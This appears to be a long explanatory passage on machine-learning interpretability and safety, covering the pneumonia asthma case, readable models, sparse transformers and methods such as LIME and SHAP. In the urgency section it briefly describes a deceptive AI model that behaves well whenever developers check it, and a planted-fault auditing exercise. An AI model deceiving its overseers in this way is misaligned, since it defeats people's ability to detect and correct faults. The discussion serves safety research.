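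Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset, which has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients. About 11 per cent of the patients had died. They trained new models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their readable models were additive models, which add up the values from a separate risk curve for each feature. One version also had ten terms for pairs of features.

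| Model | AUC | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 | No |
| LogitBoost (many small models added in sequence) | 0.849 | No |
| Additive model | 0.854 | Yes |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | Yes |

The comparison did not include a neural network, but if the 1990s networks led logistic regression by 0.02, they would have scored about 0.86. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk abstract, reports that the new additive model was as accurate as the best of those networks.

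The additive model had learned the asthma pattern again, and an expert could remove it by setting one curve to zero. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

### Would better testing have found the asthma rule?

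A larger test set from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients died with intensive care and 25 per cent would have died at home. A model that predicts 5 per cent matches the test records, so it scores better than one that predicts 25 per cent. Checking the predictions for asthmatic patients separately would only have made the model look more reliable. Caruana (2017) illustrated the general problem with a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95. He told his audience that it was not safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

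The asthma case shows that a high score is not enough, but a tester could have found the problem without understanding the model, by changing the asthma field in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and seeing the predicted risk fall. This test works on any black box. Trying each of the 46 features would not take long, although in a neural network the effect of one feature may depend on others, and there are 1,035 pairs. The tester would still have to realise that asthma should raise the predicted risk. The test is in effect a simple explanation, because it traces a change in the output to one input, so testing and explaining are less distinct than the argument implies.

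Someone could also have found the problem without looking at any model. The records showed which patients died after treatment, but the hospital wanted predictions to help it decide on treatment. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this objection in 2019. He argued that the model was "actuarially correct" about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake was using it to answer a different question. He added that with fuller treatment records, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

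London is right about where the mistake lay, but the team in the 1990s noticed it because of a readable rule. He proposes validating each system for the exact decision it will support, including in trials on patients. The team was preparing such a trial, and withheld the networks because using them might have put participants at risk.

### Four routes from explanation to safety

An explanation reduces risk only if somebody uses it. The people who might use it differ in how much time they have and what they can change.

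Developers looking for faults before release usually have time to follow up an explanation with an experiment, so even an unreliable explanation may be a useful lead. If an explanation suggests that an X-ray model relies on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, they can erase the stamp and see whether the diagnosis changes. Their main difficulties are deciding which of thousands of patterns to examine and knowing whether more testing would have been a better use of their time.

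A doctor who receives a single prediction may have only minutes to accept or override it, and she cannot repair the model. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) recommends letting physicians reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so that they can judge it better. For this to prevent harm, the explanation must be faithful for that patient, and the doctor must spot the error without already knowing the right answer. The form of the explanation also matters, because a list that gave asthma as an important factor without showing whether it raised or lowered the risk would have looked sensible.

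Monitors watch a system continuously and step in when something looks wrong. They need explanations that take little enough time and compute to produce for every output, and the reader will often be another program. False alarms are as much of a problem here as in anomaly detection.

Investigators and affected people review decisions after they are made, so an explanation can improve safety only by helping to prevent later failures. A plausible but inaccurate explanation could lead them to fix the wrong thing. The Institute for Futures Studies interview *AI’s inherent incomprehensibility is a unique flaw* argues that people also need an explanation to accept or appeal a decision about a loan, whereas a weather forecast may only need to be accurate. This is a good argument for explanation, but it is about fairness and would hold even if explanations never prevented an accident.

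### Objections and replies

Critics of medical AI have focused on whether explanations faithfully describe how the model works. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to build trust, provide transparency or reduce bias when a doctor is making a decision about an individual patient. For example, a heat map over a chest X-ray may highlight the part of the lung that contains the disease, but it does not show whether the model responded to the disease or to something else in the same place.

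Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that an explanation of this kind can be worse than none. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that they call the result "ersatz understanding" because the black box still makes the decision, but the user now falsely believes they understand it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) adds that people often use post hoc explanations to restore confidence when a model is given unfamiliar data, although the explanations may be unstable.

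These objections have much less force against a model that people can read directly, because the model is its own explanation. They also matter less to developers, who can check a doubtful explanation by experiment. Ghassemi herself holds that explanations can and should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks. Her "false hope" objection therefore applies to one way explanation might reduce risk, and leaves the argument for developers and monitors largely intact.

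Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader recognise a fault. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. Other patterns in the same model were harder to judge, such as the jumps in predicted risk at age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an artefact of the model. They could see exactly how the model used age and still not know whether to correct it.

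Readers may also mistake a correlation for a cause. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may do this, and cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Caruana and colleagues claim only that their curves raise questions for further investigation. That is reasonable for a research team with months to investigate, but it is little help to a doctor with patients waiting.

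The premise that an explanation lets someone act in time depends on who is reading it. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines a process as opaque when the responsible person cannot survey its steps from input to output in time. By this definition, the same model could be transparent to an investigator with a month and opaque to an operator with ten seconds. Timely action also requires a repair that works. Caruana and colleagues note that the remaining curves change when correlated features are removed, so if developers delete the asthma field and retrain, other features such as wheezing may take over some of its effect. Setting the asthma curve to zero after training leaves the other curves unchanged, but a neural network has no such curve to edit.

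London's broadest objection is to the claim that the benefits of explanation outweigh its drawbacks. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also relied on mistaken theories that seemed persuasive. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than the alternatives, because they believed it would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false. London concludes that careful validation matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is poor, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

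The comparison with medicines has two weaknesses. A randomised trial measures what lithium does by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who did not. A test score measures only how well predictions match the records, and the pneumonia networks scored well. London accepts this distinction and wants AI systems to go through trials too. But the result of such a trial may stop applying when a hospital changes its scanners or admission policy, which can happen within a month, whereas people's responses to lithium change little over decades.

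In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue against critics that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that most consequential predictions about people still come from simple, readable models. They attribute this partly to safety, because it is harder to anticipate in testing how a complex model will behave under every condition of use.

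Explanation does not predict those conditions either, but someone who knows what a model relies on can work out where it will fail. A doctor who knew that the asthma prediction depended on intensive care could see that it would fail in a clinic without intensive care, even if no tester had thought of such a clinic.

The amount of accuracy lost by choosing a readable model varies. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the readable model appears to have lost no accuracy. On the other 1990s dataset, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the network. Out of every hundred pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, logistic regression would have ranked about nine more incorrectly than the network. Those mistakes could also have harmed patients, and the team could not compare that harm with the harm it feared from the network.

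### The case for urgency

Dan Weld, a computer scientist who works on explanation, called understanding and trusting machines "the key problem to solve" in AI safety. In his interview with Davey (2017) in *Explainable AI*, he worried about "unknown unknowns", cases where a model is confident but wrong. For example, a classifier whose only examples of dogs were brown or black may be confident that a white dog is not a dog. Weld's team was developing separate techniques to find such blind spots, and he expected explanation to help people understand afterwards why a mistake had happened.

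*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) makes the stronger claim that many risks of generative AI follow from its opacity. Its author, Dario Amodei, heads the AI company Anthropic and was first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. His main example of such a risk is deception. Developers can question a model and watch what it does, but a deceptive model might behave well whenever they check. He compares such checks to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

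Amodei proposes using interpretability as an independent check on training, much as a researcher holds back a test set. If developers trained a model to produce reassuring internal readings, the readings would no longer be independent evidence. He therefore warns against optimising directly on them in production models, and against consulting them too often to guide a single training run.

As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team deliberately introduced a fault into a model and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can contribute to a successful investigation, but his account does not compare results with and without them, so it does not establish how much they added.

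In April 2025 Amodei thought interpretability research was urgent. He expected it to provide a reliable way of diagnosing problems within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei wanted companies to invest more in the research, and governments to use export controls on chips to gain a year or two. He also said openly that Anthropic hoped to profit from interpretability.

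In 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West described another source of pressure. TechRadar reported their concern that AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outpace human understanding. They argued that even partial understanding could help people catch risks before these became too deeply embedded to undo.

These are reasons to want explanations soon, and Amodei's point about deception is a serious reason to think that tests alone will miss some faults. But they support the premises about faithfulness and recognition much less strongly, because a problem can be urgent even if the proposed solution does not work. Urgency can even count against a research programme that needs another five to ten years, if the same money would buy useful restrictions or monitoring now.

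### What would confirm or refute each premise

Researchers can test several of the premises by planting a known fault in a model and checking the explanation against it. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so records of real systems matter too.

| Premise | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss dangerous faults | Systems pass thorough tests, including on outside data, and then cause harm through faults they had at release | Reviews of accidents trace nearly all harm to faults that ordinary tests would have caught |
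| Explanations reveal them faithfully | A method finds planted faults, and changing the feature it identifies changes the output as predicted | Sound and faulty models receive similar explanations |
| Readers recognise them | People who do not know about the fault find it more often with explanations than without, and raise few false alarms | People accept wrong outputs as often as before, or more often |
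| Readers act in time | Records show that explanations led people to delay a release, repair a model or stop an action before harm occurred | Explanations arrive too late, or their readers have no authority to act |
| The gain exceeds the alternatives | Teams with explanation tools prevent more harm than teams that spend the same time and money on testing | Teams that spend the money on testing do as well or better |

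The comparison with alternatives is the hardest to make outside a laboratory. The pneumonia team's decision may have saved lives, but nobody knows how many because the team never used the networks on patients.

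## Models built to be readable

The pneumonia team could repair the asthma fault by changing one weight because their final model was simple enough to read. Some researchers conclude that developers should build readable models from the start instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. Developers who take this advice need to know what makes a model readable and how much accuracy they give up by using one.

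### Three tests of readability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three properties that people tend to merge when they call a model transparent:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and step has a meaning that someone can put into words.
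- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

Suppose the bank's two-question tree grows until every applicant answers eleven questions. A full tree of that depth has 2,047 questions and 2,048 outcomes. A clerk can still process an applicant in a minute or two because she follows a single path, but she cannot take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore distinguishes the length of a path from the size of the model. Size matters more for safety because a fault may lie on a path that no applicant has taken yet. Lipton concludes that no kind of model is inherently readable, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

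A small model can also be hard to interpret. If its inputs are anonymised, readers can't tell what they represent, and the meaning of a weight can depend on which other inputs the model uses. In Lipton's example, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model includes age and immune deficiency. Understanding the training procedure does little to reveal faults in a finished model, but it helps when software automatically retrains a model on data that nobody has inspected.

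### Additive models

Statisticians call the kind of model that Caruana and colleagues used, with one curve for each feature, a generalised additive model. If p is the probability that an applicant will default on a loan, the model might be

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(debt) + f₂(late payments) + f₃(income).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of default, which is zero when default and repayment are equally likely. β₀ is a base value, and training fits each curve f to past records. Suppose the base is −1.0, and the curves give one applicant +0.9 for her debts, +0.6 for her late payments and −0.2 for her income. The sum is 0.3, so her risk of default is p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 57 per cent. A loan officer can see that her debts count most against her, and can work out that without the late-payment contribution the sum would be −0.3 and the risk about 43 per cent.

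Logistic regression also adds up contributions, but its curves must be straight lines. An additive model can learn that debts hardly matter up to a third of income and matter a lot beyond that. Developers often shift the curves so that each one averages zero across the population, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains. The +0.9 then measures the effect of this applicant's debts relative to the average.

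The modern form is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released as part of a Microsoft software package (*InterpretML*, 2019). *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes how it learns. The program grows a shallow decision tree that uses only one feature, then grows a tree on the next feature to predict the remaining error. It cycles through all the features many times, making only a tiny correction at each step so that the order of the features does not matter. It then combines all the trees for each feature into one curve. It can also add terms for pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps. To score an applicant, the finished model looks up one number per term and adds them.

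The curves describe the model exactly, but they are less reliable as a description of the real world. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models of similar accuracy can have quite different curves. Two banks with similarly accurate models could therefore show their experts different curves for how debt affects default.

### Rule lists

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a rule list that an algorithm learned from court data in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

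1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The CORELS algorithm searches for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without examining them. It found the best list for the Broward data in under a minute. Older methods add conditions one at a time and, according to Rudin, may use 200 when five would be enough.

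Anyone can read this list and object to it. The first rule predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. A judge might reject that rule even if it fits the data well.

### Concept bottleneck models

Rules and curves are readable only if their inputs mean something to people, and individual pixels don't. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) splits the prediction into two stages. A neural network first estimates a set of concepts that people have named, and a second stage predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. If the model gives bone spurs a value of 0.1 but a radiologist can clearly see one, she can change the value to 1, and the second stage recalculates the severity. However, she can't inspect how the network gets from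 pixels to concepts.

A concept's name may also be misleading. One model in the 2020 paper learned concept values that did not match the true concepts well, and replacing them with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. The second stage evidently relied on information other than the labeled concepts. This can happen because a value such as 0.62 can encode more than the probability of a bone spur, and training favors encoding anything that helps predict the answer. Researchers call this leakage. It undermines the correction procedure because a radiologist who corrects one concept may also erase other information the model was using.

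Allowing only yes or no for each concept reduces leakage but can also reduce accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with yes-or-no concepts started with much lower accuracy than the paper's own models, which limit leakage by penalising surplus information during training. The yes-or-no models also improved more slowly when only a few concepts were corrected. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so these results assume a user who is always right.

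### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, developers should use a readable model rather than a black box with an explanation attached. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. The explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because then it could replace the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent of cases, and users do not know which cases those are.

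A model that closely imitates another may also rely on different features. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

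Rudin's statement that explanations "must be wrong" is too broad, because an explanation can be partial and still true. If a program confirms that a black-box model would have approved a rejected applicant with $1,000 less debt, that is an exact fact about the model, although it leaves most of the model unexplained. Rudin objects to such explanations on practical grounds, because the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest one for the applicant to make.

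Rudin's points about how people use these systems are stronger. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The score also does not account for how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. They could see the omission in a three-rule list. However, people may still miss faults in a readable model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

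All of this would matter less if black boxes were much more accurate, but Rudin calls it a myth that they must be. Her theoretical reason is that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. The larger and more varied this "Rashomon set" of models is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. The argument makes it plausible that accurate, readable models exist but gives no method for finding them, and Rudin accepts that the search can be computationally hard and require experts whom many organisations lack. She suggests that regulators could forbid a black box in certain high-stakes uses when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require sellers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

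### Accuracy on tables

Rudin reports that the three-rule list and COMPAS have similar error rates in Broward County. This is weak evidence that complexity doesn't improve accuracy, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as she notes, people could probably read it if its owner published it. A better test is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

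Nori and colleagues compared their EBM with four other methods on five datasets, using default settings for every method. The EBM had the highest AUC, or tied for it, on four datasets. On the fifth, a credit-card fraud dataset, it scored 0.975, against 0.981 for XGBoost, a leading black-box method built from many decision trees. LightGBM, a similar method, scored only 0.685 on that dataset, which suggests that untuned settings can badly distort a comparison.

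*TabArena* (2025) introduced a larger and more careful benchmark, with 51 datasets and tuned versions of each method. It gives methods Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. The table gives recent results from *TabAbax* (2026). The last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was, on average.

| Method | Readable? | Elo | Error of best method is lower by |
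|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, untuned | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and averaged | Less so, since it averages several models | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| EBM, untuned | Yes | 1,192 | 22.2% |
| LightGBM, untuned | No | 1,184 | 21.3% |
| Linear model, tuned and averaged | Less so, for the same reason | 988 | 33.8% |

Without tuning, the EBM is level with LightGBM, which supports Rudin. With tuning, it falls 156 points behind, which on the usual Elo scale means that LightGBM would win on about 71 per cent of datasets. It trails Kumo-Tabular by 703 points, which gives Kumo-Tabular an expected win rate of about 98 per cent. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many tables and then applied to a new one. The lead of these models is recent, as the top entry in TabArena was only 37 points ahead of LightGBM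 in June 2025.

An average error reduction of a fifth would raise an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.92, which could matter in a hospital. Credit data no longer look like a safe exception either. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that one such model, TabPFN-3, had a higher AUC than CatBoost, a strong tree-based method, on 13 of 14 credit-default datasets, though this count does not show how large the differences were.

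*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models do worst where the answer depends on several features acting together, but remain competitive on small tables. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at classification. Developers may therefore have to try several kinds of readable model before concluding that none is good enough.

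Rudin reasonably objects that the benchmarks use fixed datasets. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more. A model can also score well on a benchmark by using patterns like the asthma rule, as long as they hold in the test records. Her premise is still false as a general claim about test scores, but a readable model with a lower score would not necessarily do worse in use. Her weaker proposal, that sellers should report the accuracy of readable alternatives, fits this evidence well.

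### Accuracy on images

Rudin concedes that deep learning has a large advantage on images, and proposes making part of the network readable. In a prototype network, training picks out patches of the training images as typical of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. The network classifies a new image by comparing it with these patches and adding up the weighted similarities. Rudin writes that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. Chen, Li and colleagues tested the design on 200 species of bird in 2019 and reported that it lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. But users who can see that the network matched two patches still don't know what made them similar, because ordinary opaque layers compute the similarity.

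### Language models with few connections

Readability has much greater drawbacks for language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to trace.

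The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could perform a task while every other unit was held at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well. Disabling only the circuit made the model much worse at the task.

One circuit, with just nine connections, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

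Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to omit the second bracket. Both the complete model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. Someone could have found the fault by testing long lists, but the researchers knew to run that test because they understood the circuit.

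These are favourable cases, since Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit. In the more complicated circuits, some units still served several purposes. They also acknowledge that freezing units at their average value is an imperfect check that a circuit is faithful. A whole sparse model remains far too large for anyone to work through by hand.

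Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, highlights the finding that larger sparse models can have smaller circuits at the same level of performance, which improves the trade-off between ability and readability but does not remove it.

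Later work has examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models it tested.

Gao and colleagues also used a sparse model to try to interpret an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges" that translate internal activity between them. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, it became much more likely to write the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest building sparse models of this kind for narrow but important behaviours such as deception, which would take fewer resources than making a whole language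 model readable.

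## Explaining single decisions of a finished model

Organisations that already have an accurate black-box model rarely want to replace it, so they compute explanations for it afterwards. The most widely used methods explain one decision at a time. Most produce an attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the credit for the output. These methods work on almost any model, including those already in use. Researchers have spent about a decade testing whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

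### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which relies on the fact that a complicated function often looks nearly straight if one examines a small enough piece of it. To explain why a classifier put an email in a certain category, the program works as follows:

1. It splits the email into words, each of which can be present or absent.
2. It makes several thousand copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy.
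3. It gives each copy z a weight w(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a linear model g that uses at most K words, choosing the one that makes the sum of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as it can, where f is the classifier's output.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. If "invoice" has a coefficient of 0.3, keeping that word raised the output by about 0.3 among copies close to the original. For images, the program greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

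Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model will fit badly if the classifier's output curves sharply even near the original. The choice of parts can also hide the reason for a decision. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that the sepia tone is the reason, because the tone is everywhere. Since the copies are random, a second run can also produce a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this kind of uncertainty and warns users not to overlook it.

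### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley derived a formula for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Researchers later used it to divide a model's prediction among its input features. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on this work in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called their version SHAP.

Suppose the bank's model predicts an applicant's probability of default from two facts: large debts (A) and a missed payment (B). It gives 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with A only, 0.20 with B only and 0.60 with both. The applicant has both. If n is the number of features, the share of feature i is

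φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. Imagine adding the features one at a time in random order. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i, so φᵢ is the average change in output when i arrives. Two features have two possible orders, each with a weight of one half:

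- A: ½(0.30 − 0.10) + ½(0.60 − 0.20) = 0.30
- B: ½(0.20 − 0.10) + ½(0.60 − 0.30) = 0.20

The shares add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.60 and 0.10. On their own, A adds 0.20 and B adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally. Someone who sees only "debts: 0.30" cannot tell that a third of this share depends on the missed payment.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive way to divide a model's output among its features that has three properties. The shares and a base value add up to the output, an absent feature gets a share of zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share doesn't fall. Calculating the shares exactly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, since the 46 features in the pneumonia data already have about 70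 trillion combinations. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the shares from a sample of combinations. One of their methods uses LIME with weights that make its coefficients equal the Shapley values.

The formula requires outputs for applicants with some features absent, but most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what replaces it. Suppose half of the bank's past applicants had both large debts and a missed payment, and the other half had neither.

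| What "absent" means | Neither known | A only | B only | Both | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to "no" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fill it in from random past applicants | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Fill it in from past applicants who match on the known feature | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row. In the last row the shares are equal because A and B always occurred together, so knowing either one reveals the other. This version can credit a feature that the model never uses. If the model used only debts, giving 0.60 to people who had them and 0.10 to everyone else, the missed payment would still get 0.125. The second version avoids this problem but runs the model on combinations that no past applicant had, where its output may mean little. Lundberg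 and Lee define SHAP as the third version but usually estimate it with the second, by assuming that the features are independent.

### Gradients and heat maps

The gradient calculation used in training can also show how an output changes with each pixel of an image. The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by the size of this gradient. The map can fail when the network is very confident, because a small change to any pixel then has almost no effect on the output.

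*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with this. The method starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the loan example, let a and b measure debts and missed payments on a scale from 0 to 1, and let f = 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.20ab, which reproduces the four outputs above. At a = b = 1, the plain gradients are 0.40 for a and 0.30 for b. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), they average 0.30 and 0.20. Integrated gradients therefore give the same shares as the Shapley formula for this model, though the two can differ in general.

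A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, and calls the choice of baseline an open question. The choice matters because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the input equals the baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel therefore gets a share of zero, however much the network relies on it.

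The 2017 paper argued for integrated gradients from axioms, such as that two networks with identical outputs should receive identical attributions. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's claim that only integrated gradients satisfied these axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. This gives people who accept those axioms a reason to use the method, but it does not show that the attributions answer a particular user's question.

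The tests below cover three variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, a late stage of an image network, and produces a coarser heat map.

### Counterfactual explanations

Someone refused a loan may get little use from knowing how much each input contributed to the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different, for example that the bank would have granted the loan had their income been $4,000 higher. The aim was to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

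To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered application x′ that makes

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. Here y is the desired output, d measures how far x′ is from the real application x, and the program raises λ until the decision changes. Anyone with access to the model can check the result by running it on x′.

The result depends on how d measures distance. Someone has to decide whether $4,000 of income is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment, and a different answer produces a different explanation. A program that returns only the nearest counterfactual may never mention postcodes, even if a different postcode would also have reversed the decision. The advice may also fail in practice, because an applicant who changes jobs to earn the extra $4,000 might lose credit for long service with one employer.

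Images present another difficulty because the nearest image that the model classifies differently usually looks identical to the original, as in the adversarial attacks described earlier. Researchers therefore add a second network to keep the altered image realistic.

### Faults that explanations helped to find

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94 per cent of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 89 per cent on the original test and 69 per cent on the web pages, so a developer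 who went by the test score would have chosen the model that did worse on the web pages.

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs had snow behind them, and none of the huskies did. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a wolf without snow that it called a husky and a husky in snow that it called a wolf. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

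This improvement is real, but the conditions were favourable. The students had all taken a machine-learning course, the fault was easy to see, and both mistakes pointed to it. No comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change.

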